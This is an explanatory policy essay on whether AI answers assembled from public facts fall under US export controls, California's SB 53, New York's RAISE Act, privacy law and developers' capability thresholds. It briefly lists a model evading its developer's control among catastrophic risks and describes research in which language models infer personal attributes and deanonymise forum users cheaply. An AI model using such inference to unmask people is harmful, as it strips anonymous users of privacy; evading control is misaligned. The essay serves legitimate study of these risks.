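The EAR also forbid Americans to provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. According to BIS's 2009 opinion, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A tester who gets a model to describe how to develop such weapons might therefore worry about breaking this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should not count as a violation, but they want BIS to say so.

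It is hard to tell how much testing the rules have prevented. Bloomfield and colleagues do not name any evaluation that a developer cancelled or any tester whom the government penalised. Their best evidence that the rules hinder testing in practice is a submission OpenAI made to the White House in October 2025. The company listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI has an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but here it was asking for permission to do more safety work with fewer delays.

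Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exception in each set of rules for approved organisations. It could cover only experts from low-risk countries and require staff screening, periodic audits and records that the government can inspect. They also want the agencies to keep developers responsible for what their public models reveal, because the threat of liability encourages testing.

Foreign employees' use of a developer's unreleased models raises the same issue outside formal tests, because those models may be more capable and have fewer safeguards than the public versions. Developers could address this with technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use. These plans include staff screening, training, access limits and regular audits. A developer could also log what its employees ask the models.

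### Guidance on outputs

Neither DDTC nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when Khawam and Schnabel wrote their article, and neither appears to have done so by early December 2026. As of August, the ITAR's definition of technical data did not mention AI. BIS last amended its definition of "published" in April 2024.

In November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced licences for chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 measure that extended controls to some model weights but that the government never enforced. The changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern data centres, chip exports and chip manufacturing,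 and do not address whether a developer may send a foreign user the drying time.

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power under current law. Even if Congress passed the bill, BIS or a court would still have to decide when a conclusion drawn from published facts counts as published.

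Khawam and Schnabel want the agencies to set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for ordinary dual-use items. They don't ask for perfect compliance, which they consider unachievable while users can get round safeguards. They also want the agencies to consider whether foreign models already give the same answers. The EAR allow BIS to relax controls when comparable items are available abroad, but BIS has to assess items case by case, and a model can produce information about thousands of them.

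## Public-information exclusions in frontier AI laws

Export controls exempt published information but do not specify whether that includes a conclusion nobody has written down. SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, has an exemption for information that a model gives a user if it is already public "in a substantially similar form". How this exemption applies to an answer assembled from scattered public facts depends on what that phrase means.

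### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They include the language models behind chatbots.

The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

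- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks that come from a model's answers when what they tell the user is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". Foundation models don't count as public sources for this purpose. For example, if a model paraphrases a manual that anyone can download, the paraphrase doesn't create a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, however dangerous the manual is.

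This exemption matters mainly for help with weapons, because a model that carries out a cyberattack is doing more than giving information. Help with weapons can also go beyond information, such as when a model diagnoses a user's failed experiment from a photograph, which no public page can do.

### How the wording changed

An earlier California bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), instead excluded harms resulting from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the models the bill covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

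Commenters on *My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong forum post supporting the bill, disagreed about what this meant. One argued that a developer could be liable for supplying public information that an ordinary person wouldn't know. Another replied that the bill's word was "accessible", not "known", and that smaller models already made nearly all published information accessible to ordinary people. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune from one of those, so a cheaper model could count as a public source. On this reading, a developer would have been liable only if its model did new intellectual work that was essential to the harm.

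The exemption was a late addition to SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists it among recent changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Others removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis doesn't identify who asked for the exemption. Both it and the Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quote a letter from three industry groups, but the quoted parts don't mention the exemption.

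The committee's analysis provides better evidence of purpose in its explanation of the definition of catastrophic risk. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. The committee accepted that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but wrote that a frontier model can "synthesize that information and guide a user" in making a new one. This suggests that the legislature was worried about synthesis in particular, although the passage doesn't discuss the exemption itself.

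| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to get the information | "An ordinary person", reasonably | The public |
| Does its form matter? | The bill doesn't mention form | It must be "substantially similar" |
| Sources that don't count | Models covered by the bill and their derivatives | All foundation models |

### Reading the clause

No court appears to have interpreted the clause, so what follows is analysis of its wording, not settled law.

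"Information" could mean each fact in an answer, in which case a developer could look for a public source for each sentence. It could also mean the answer as a whole, including the choice of facts and the order of the steps. On that reading, finding every fact in public sources might not make the answer itself public, just as a hardware catalogue that lists every screw in a bookcase is not a set of assembly instructions.

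The word "form" supports the second reading. If the legislature had wanted to exempt every public fact, however a model arranged it, it could have left the word out. A beginner's guide in 12 steps does not have the same form as 12 journal articles that each contain one step. But "substantially similar" means a developer doesn't need an exact match, so a paraphrase or a conversion from litres to gallons should qualify.

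Developers have a good argument against reading "form" too strictly. Models rarely copy a whole page, so if every new selection of facts lost the exemption, it would protect little beyond quotation and close paraphrase. That would be an odd result for a clause the legislature added to narrow the bill. But courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which include informing the public about serious risks, and this favours a narrow exemption.

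It is also unclear how hard information can be to find or understand and still count as "accessible". SB 53 dropped SB 1047's reference to an "ordinary person", so an article in a specialist journal seems to count even if most people couldn't find or understand it. The requirement that the public version be in a similar form may restore some of that limit, because a plain explanation for beginners differs from a technical paper.

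One LessWrong commenter compared a model to a popular video lecturer on bioengineering. The commenter argued that nobody would hold the lecturer liable if a viewer later made a weapon, so it made no sense to hold a developer liable when its model explains the same material. SB 53 partly accommodates this objection, because a model's explanation is probably in a substantially similar form to an equally clear lecture that is already online. The objection is weaker when a model answers one user's questions about a particular project, as a private tutor would.

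The clause doesn't require the information to have been published lawfully, so a leaked document on an open website seems to count, although it might not under the arms export rules. It also doesn't require the source to be independent of the developer. Another commenter pointed out that the similar exemption in SB 1047 would have rewarded people for making dangerous information easier to find.

### Why other models don't count

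If other models counted as public sources, a developer could claim the exemption for any information a competitor's model already provides, and the exemption would grow with every release. SB 1047 ruled out other models as sources only if they were large enough to be covered by the bill. SB 53 rules out all foundation models, including small open-weight ones, so the baseline remains what people can find without AI.

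This baseline will be hard to apply to web pages that a model wrote. If a user posts a chatbot's answer on a blog, the information came from a foundation model, even though the blog isn't one. The word "otherwise" suggests that a copy of the model's own answer shouldn't count, but a developer may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote a page.

Ruling out all models as public sources can also overstate the risk from a new one. If a free model already gives the same dangerous answer, a second model that gives it may change very little. The second model's developer couldn't use the exemption, but it could argue that its model doesn't "materially contribute" to the harm.

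*My takes on SB 1047* interprets a similar requirement in the earlier bill as meaning that the harm would not have happened without the model. On that view, a model that halved a terrorist's costs probably wouldn't meet the test, while one that cut them by a factor of 100 probably would. The post says that the concept is not well established in law, so a court might set the threshold elsewhere.

### Three answers about the factory

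Nobody could cause a disaster by knowing that a factory makes 100 units a day, so SB 53 wouldn't apply to the factory example. The example can still show how the readings differ if we assume that the figure is dangerous enough for the law to apply. A model might repeat the permit's sentence on water use, list the three published figures without drawing a conclusion, or state the daily output. In the table, "counts" means that the exemption doesn't apply, so the answer could contribute to a catastrophic risk.

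| Reading of the exemption | Repeats the permit | Lists all three figures | States 100 units a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact needs a public source | Exempt | Exempt | Counts |
| The whole answer needs a similar public source | Exempt | Counts | Counts |
| Whatever public facts imply is also public | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Repeating the permit is exempt on any reading. The daily output is exempt only if the law treats everything that public facts imply as public, and the text gives little support for that. Three documents on three websites are not similar in form to a single number that appears in none of them. Treating whatever public facts imply as public could also exempt the committee's own example, instructions for a previously unknown pathogen, if published biology implied them. The stated result is therefore probably not exempt, even if the model shows its working and every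 input is exempt.

The list of three figures is the hardest case because how much it adds depends on whether the user already knew which documents to look for. The committee's distinction between searching and synthesising supports counting the list, but a search engine given the right words might also return all three documents on one page.

A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the list of three figures counts. The argument for counting it would be much stronger if a model had chosen 50 facts from 50 papers and arranged them in a working order, because the selection would then provide most of the help. The new rinsing process is extrapolation and would count on every reading, because no source contains or implies it.

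SB 53 doesn't say which side has to prove whether a matching public source exists, and this may matter as much as how the exemption is interpreted. A developer needs to find only one such source to claim the exemption, while an opponent would have to show that none exists, which, as Swanson observed, no search can establish.

### What depends on the exemption

SB 53 does not prohibit any model output, so a developer would not break the law just because its model stated the daily output figure, even if that figure counted towards a catastrophic risk. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

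SB 53 mostly requires developers to assess risks and disclose what they find. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks and reduce them. They must also summarise the results when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

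Smaller frontier developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees with safety responsibilities who report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

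A developer that checks each fact separately could leave a dangerous plan out of its assessments because every fact in the plan is public. If someone then used the plan to kill people, the developer could argue that the deaths didn't result from a "catastrophic risk", so it had no incident to report. A developer that compares whole answers with public sources would have to assess the plan before release and report the deaths.

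The developer makes this judgement first, usually before the model has given the answers in question. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, and a court would then have to interpret the clause. The penalty applies only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue.

The law also excuses statements about risk that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer with a defensible reading of the exemption is therefore unlikely to be penalised under the rule on misleading statements. This protection doesn't cover failure to report an incident.

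A developer can limit its own use of the exemption by promising in its published framework to test for dangerous combinations of public facts. Large developers are legally required to follow their published frameworks, so the Attorney General could enforce that promise. A court or the legislature would probably have to clarify the exemption itself. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to three definitions every year, but "catastrophic risk" is not one of them.

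### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains California's exemption word for word. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also matches California's definition of catastrophic risk. A ruling on the clause in one state would not bind courts in the other, but they would probably take it seriously.

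The original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, made a developer responsible for harm that another person inflicted only if, among other conditions, the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it and the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

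New York will have more ways to question a developer's judgement. Wiley reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. If that power extends to definitions, the office could clarify "substantially similar form" without waiting for a lawsuit. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that a research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review developers' frameworks. The same article puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the deadline for reporting serious incidents at 72 hours. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

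Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Illinois requires outside evaluation, which California and New York leave optional. An outside evaluator could challenge a developer's decision to leave a risk out of its assessment.

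The European Union's rules, which include a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of these state laws. CSIS gives large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as examples of the additional harms. A developer that relied on the public-information exclusion in California's SB 53 might still need to assess risks for the EU that SB 53 doesn't cover.

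### Could federal law override the state laws?

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law pre-empts, or overrides, conflicting state law. In field pre-emption, federal law controls a subject so completely that states cannot regulate it even without a direct conflict. Zhang and Henderson argue that field pre-emption may apply to nuclear information.

SB 1047 would have made developers liable if their models supplied novel or non-public weapons information that led to mass casualties. Zhang and Henderson argue that the federal government may have exclusive authority over such information when it concerns nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act already restricts it and has no clause preserving state law.

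The argument is weaker against SB 53, which requires disclosure and does not restrict model output. A court might still object to a state requiring companies to publish assessments of how well their models help people build nuclear weapons. But SB 53 lets developers redact details to protect national security or comply with federal law, which reduces the conflict. The law also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. A successful challenge on nuclear information would probably leave the duties on chemical and biological weapons in place.

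The two laws also treat public information in opposite ways. A weapon design on a public website could fall under SB 53's exemption and still be Restricted Data under the federal Act. The state exemption would not protect a developer from federal prosecution.

Congress could replace the state laws entirely. According to 張, it had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November 2026, and it does not appear to have done so by early December. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would pre-empt them.

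In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published a plan it called "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. If Congress copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, federal courts would have to decide what "a substantially similar form" means.

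## Personal information inferred from public posts

It is hard to test whether a model can work out a weapon design from public facts, because anyone marking its answers would need to know the secret. Inferences about people are much easier to check. If a model concludes from someone's forum comments that she lives in Melbourne and is in her forties, researchers who already know her age and city can mark the answer. The two cases also raise a similar legal question, because California's privacy law, like SB 53, makes an exception for public information.

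### How remarks narrow the field

Suppose an anonymous forum user lives in a country with 10 million adults. Over two years, he posts four remarks that don't seem to reveal who he is.

| Remark | What it suggests | Share of remaining people who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| His tram to work waits for a swing bridge | He lives in the only city with both | 1 in 25 | 400,000 |
| His street hangs out lanterns for a saint's day | He lives in the one district with this custom | 1 in 20 | 20,000 |
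| His first student bus pass cost 12 crowns | He is 41 to 44, because the price soon changed | 1 in 16 | 1,250 |
| He earns slightly too much for the childcare discount | He has a young child and an income just above the limit | 1 in 50 | 25 |

After k clues, the number of people left is N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where N is the starting population and each p is the share of the remaining people who fit that clue. Clues that overlap add little. A second remark about the tram would exclude hardly anyone, because the first already placed him in the city. Clues can also mislead. If he grew up abroad and bought his bus pass there, the third step gives the wrong age and excludes him.

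Attribute inference means working out details such as his district, age and income, which might be enough for an advertiser. Deanonymisation means finding his name, and a fifth remark, perhaps about his job, could make this possible if it fits only one person in 25. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and gender single out 87% of Americans. This is possible because 365 birthdays, 80 birth years and two genders give 58,400 combinations, far more than the number of people in a typical postcode.

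These inferences are mostly synthesis on the scale from recall to extrapolation, because each combines a remark with a public fact about trams, customs or prices. The conclusions are only probable, unlike the result of the division in the factory example.

### 520 Reddit profiles

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first comprehensive test of whether language models can infer personal information from public posts. They took 520 random Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could tell about eight personal attributes. They kept the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of and asked nine models to infer the same attributes.

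OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and the right answer was among its first three guesses 95.2% of the time.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter was in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre.

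Unlike the models, the human labellers could use a search engine for the hardest cases and see which forum each comment came from, which sometimes revealed the answer (a forum about Houston, for example). The researchers estimate that labelling with the models still cost only a hundredth as much and took a 240th of the time. At that speed, the 112 hours of human labelling would take about 28 minutes.

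The "known answers" were the researchers' own inferences, which nobody checked with the Reddit users, so the 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers. The test could not show whether GPT-4 notices things that people miss, because it left out any attribute the labellers couldn't infer. About a quarter of the original labels were in the easiest category, where the writer often more or less states the answer, so some of the successes are closer to retrieval than to synthesis. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, since the researchers checked for it and found only a few common quotations and web addresses.

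Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that deleted every place, age, date, organisation and sum of money it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text without place names. Across the attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest cases, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, of which there were at most 20.

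This is some of the best evidence that a model can still infer a conclusion after explicit statements of it are deleted. Critics of data filtering suspect the same is true of hazardous knowledge. It does not test filtering directly, because GPT-4 had the remaining clues in its prompt and did not have to recall them from training.

### Longer profiles, and invented ones

Later systems infer far more than eight attributes. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AutoProfiler, which produced an average of 86 attributes for each Reddit user it examined. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on both the posts and images of more than 500 invented people. The models inferred attributes more accurately and efficiently than human participants did. Invented profiles protect real people's privacy and have known correct answers, but they may contain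 clearer clues than real profiles do.

By September 2026 researchers could also trace inferences to particular posts. *GraphProfiler* (2026) presents a system that got 86.7% of attributes right on one standard set of profiles and 84.6% on another, and cited supporting posts for over 98% of its answers. Deleting the cited posts reduced its accuracy much more than deleting the same number at random. This suggests the citations are mostly genuine, and that people could protect themselves by removing a few posts instead of their whole history. The system's accuracy is close to GPT-4's in 2023, but the two were tested on different profiles, so the figures don't show whether models have improved.

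Models do worse when the question is more precise. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) gave four models 50 tweets from each user and asked for the user's occupation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did about equally well with broad categories, and both did worse with narrower ones.

Models also make things up. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested what models write about a user after learning a few facts. Nearly half of what they treated as known about the user was something the user had never told them, and they invented details most often about attributes that are hard to observe. Some of the additions were reasonable guesses, but others were stereotypes or had no basis. A profile with 86 entries may therefore mix good inferences with fabrications, and its reader may be unable to tell them apart.

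### From an anonymous account to a name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could go on to identify people. They measured recall, the share of identifiable people whom the system correctly identified, and precision, the share of its identifications that were correct. A system can raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, but it will then identify fewer people.

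In one experiment, researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and handles, then gave a model with web search a description based on each user's posts. The model correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and declined to answer in most of the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers say a human investigator could take hours to do the same.

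The researchers also tried it on real anonymous material, using partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, in which 125 scientists discussed their use of AI. They selected 33 who had discussed their past research, and the model appears to have correctly identified nine of them and misidentified two. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves, so the figures are less certain.

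For larger tests, the researchers built a system that searches a fixed set of candidates. The table shows how many people it found when they required 99% precision. The older method, originally used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film ratings, compares structured lists instead of reading text.

| Task | Candidates | Recall with models | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
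| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a user's posts in a general film forum with posts in specialist ones | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's older comments with newer ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

In the film task, the system found users more often when they had mentioned more films in both places. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

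In these tests every person had a match among the candidates. A real investigator often won't know whether the person has another account at all, and this matters a great deal for precision. Let π be the share of people who do have a match. Then

precision = π·T / (π·T + π·F + (1 − π)·G),

where T is the rate of correct matches and F the rate of wrong ones among people who have a match, and G is the rate at which the system names somebody for people who have none. Suppose T is 50% and both F and G are 2%. If everyone has a match, 96% of identifications are correct. If only one person in a hundred does, the figure drops to 20%. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their system could keep 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, by answering only when very confident, but it would then find about 9% of the people who could be found.

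The real-world success rate is probably lower than in these tests. People who link their accounts to LinkedIn aren't trying very hard to stay anonymous, and the edited profiles still included details such as employers. Two halves of one person's Reddit history are also more alike than a public account and an anonymous one kept carefully separate. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high but argue that the rate of false identifications should hold outside the tests. That is plausible, but they can't check it on people whose identities are unknown.

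The models used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. They mainly made the work cheap enough to do to thousands of people, most of whom no investigator would have bothered with. Anonymous users had relied on this lack of attention for protection, even though their posts were public. The defence that the information was already available is therefore weaker here than it first looks, even if models never find anything a determined person would miss.

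### California's exemption and the Attorney General

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people the right to ask businesses to disclose, delete or stop selling their personal information. The Act covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it wouldn't apply to a stalker working alone. Its definition of personal information expressly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone, but it excludes "publicly available" information.

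*Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), the Attorney General's formal answer to a state legislator's question, concludes that people have a right to see an inference a business has made about them if it meets two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information listed in the Act, and must be using it to build a profile of the person. Working out a full postcode to deliver a parcel, then deleting it, would not meet the second condition.

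On the first condition, the Act's list includes property records and other information that anyone can look up, and Bonta and Lee noted that it does not distinguish between public and private sources. They therefore concluded that a business must disclose an inference drawn wholly or partly from public information "even if the public information itself need not be disclosed". On this reading, the forum user's age would be exempt if he had posted it, but it is personal information if a data broker works it out from the price of his bus pass and adds it to a profile.

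The opinion is unusually direct authority for treating a conclusion separately from its public inputs, though courts may give such opinions weight without having to follow them. The opinion's examples of public sources, such as tax rolls and birth records, are all government records, the only kind exempt under the original Act. In 2020, voters widened the exemption to cover information that a business reasonably believes a person has made public, which would include most open forum posts. Bonta and Lee wrote that the 2020 changes did not affect their conclusions, and their reasoning seems to apply equally to posts.

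The right to see an inference doesn't let a person prevent it. Businesses can also withhold genuine trade secrets, although Bonta and Lee distinguished the secret algorithm from the conclusions it produces about individuals. It was less clear whether people could have inferences deleted, because the Act's deletion right covered only information collected from them. National Law Review's *California Attorney General Clarifies Inferences Are Personal Information* suggested that businesses arguably didn't have to delete their own inferences.

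A 2026 law, SB 923, may have closed this gap. According to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), it extends the right to delete to information that a business collected about the person. Bonta and Lee had already read "collected about" to include a business's own inferences, so the new right probably covers them too, though no court appears to have ruled on this. Governor Newsom also signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying on automated systems to infer employees' protected characteristics. That law restricts inference itself, which the CCPA mostly does not.

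### Attempts to narrow the exemption

California legislators have twice tried and failed to narrow what counts as public information on the web. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) describes a proposal to exclude from that category anything a business gathers by automated mass scraping. Industry groups objected that public information doesn't become private because of how someone collects it, and the bill's author dropped the proposal.

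The second bill, SB 435, would have removed the "reasonable basis to believe" test and another exemption, for information that a person shares without restricting its audience. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, recommended that the state's privacy agency support the bill, partly because data brokers use scraped information to build detailed profiles. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026) quotes the law professor Daniel Solove, who argues that making obscure information easy to find changes how private it is. The deanonymisation results support this argument. Business groups replied that companies can't investigate how every fact became public, and that the bill would penalise honest mistakes. According to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, the bill passed the Senate 39–0 but stalled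 in an Assembly committee on 13 August 2026.

IAPP's *New laws in California look to the future of privacy and AI* reports that, under the part of AB 1008 that did become law, personal information can now exist in AI systems "that are capable of outputting personal information". This description fits a model that has memorised somebody's phone number. But almost any capable model can infer a stranger's city from a post in its prompt, and it would be odd to say that its weights already contained the stranger's personal information. The same problem arises with the suggestion that open weights could be Restricted Data because a model can work out a weapon design.

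### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" and has no general exemption for public information. A public post about someone is therefore personal data, and so is a conclusion drawn from it about that person. A company that scrapes posts to build profiles needs a legal ground and usually has to tell the people concerned. The regulation doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity.

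Companies generally may not process sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, but one exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice limit how far a company could use this exception for inferences.

In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people to declare their partners' names, which an official body then published online. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, and the court held that this was enough for the EU's stricter rules on sensitive data to apply. In 2024 it ruled on a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The court held that his public statement did not allow Meta to collect and analyse other data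 about his orientation to personalise advertising.

A data broker might infer from the lantern remark that the forum user is religious. In California, the user could ask to see the inference and probably have it deleted. In the EU, the broker would probably need the user's explicit consent or another specific exception before making the inference, because hanging out lanterns is hardly a public declaration of faith.

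### Drying times have no data subject

The opinion's main idea could apply to technical information. It shows that a law can coherently exempt public facts but cover a new conclusion drawn from them. Someone who thinks export controls already cover an unpublished drying time could cite it as an analogy. But the CCPA lists inferences in its definition of personal information, and the export rules have no similar provision for technical data. A developer could reply that legislators include inferences explicitly when they want a law to cover them.

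Privacy law also has different reasons for covering inferences. It protects the person an inference is about, who can ask to see it, correct it or object to it, whereas a technical detail such as a drying time isn't about anyone. The main remedy in the opinion, disclosure to the person concerned, would make no sense for a weapon design because disclosure is the harm. Bonta and Lee noted that a false inference, for example that someone has an addiction, can be especially painful, so privacy law has good reason to cover mistakes. A design that doesn't work is much less likely to count as controlled information.

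The experimental results don't transfer easily to long technical procedures either. Models are trained on enormous amounts of text by and about people, and many personal attributes have only a few possible values, so a model that always guessed "male" would often be right about sex. An advertiser can profit from a profile that is right 85% of the time, but that accuracy would rarely be enough for each step of a long procedure, because the errors accumulate.

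## Rules that judge the model's abilities

Under most of the laws covered so far, a lawyer has to ask what an answer contains and whether someone has already published it. Regulators and developers can largely avoid both questions by asking what people can do with a model that they couldn't do without it.

Suppose a government wanted to protect factories' confidential output figures. Under a rule about answers, if the model said a factory made 100 units a day, the government would have to find out whether anyone had published that figure, then repeat the search for every other factory. Under a rule about abilities, it could ask analysts to estimate the output of 50 factories whose true figures it already knew. If analysts with a search engine came close for five factories and analysts with the model came close for 35, the government could restrict the model without knowing how the model reached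 any of its estimates.

This approach treats the model as a reasoning system, so the origin of its training data matters less. A developer couldn't defend the model by showing that it had learned only from public text. Removing every water permit from the training data wouldn't help either if the model could still estimate output from lorry traffic. Public information is still part of the baseline, because the analysts with a search engine can read all of it.

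### Thresholds for biological and chemical misuse

Leading developers have written such rules for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of ability, High and Critical, and OpenAI (2026) has since confirmed that the framework is still the foundation of its approach. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has separate thresholds for known and new kinds of weapon.

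| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What they could do | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do all the work through connected equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model make a new or regulated one | None stated for this level | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
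| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and use them | None stated | Filters on requests and answers, access controls and security measures |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | Develop weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers |

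OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds both depend on how much difference a model makes. OpenAI's High threshold requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which is help that people wouldn't otherwise have had. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons applies to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle. Without such a model, a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide.

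A fixed baseline prevents a developer from dismissing each new model as a small improvement on the last. But it gets harder to use over time, because testers have to estimate how well people would do with only tools that hardly anyone still uses on their own.

Both companies can take rivals into account when they decide how to respond. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only after judging that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If comparisons with other companies' models play a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, notes that Anthropic promises to keep its basic protections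 against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

### How a developer decides

OpenAI starts with automated tests, for which it sets indicative scores in advance. It uses versions of the model that almost never refuse, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. It treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get better results from the model. A group of company leaders reviews the results and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials. The group makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

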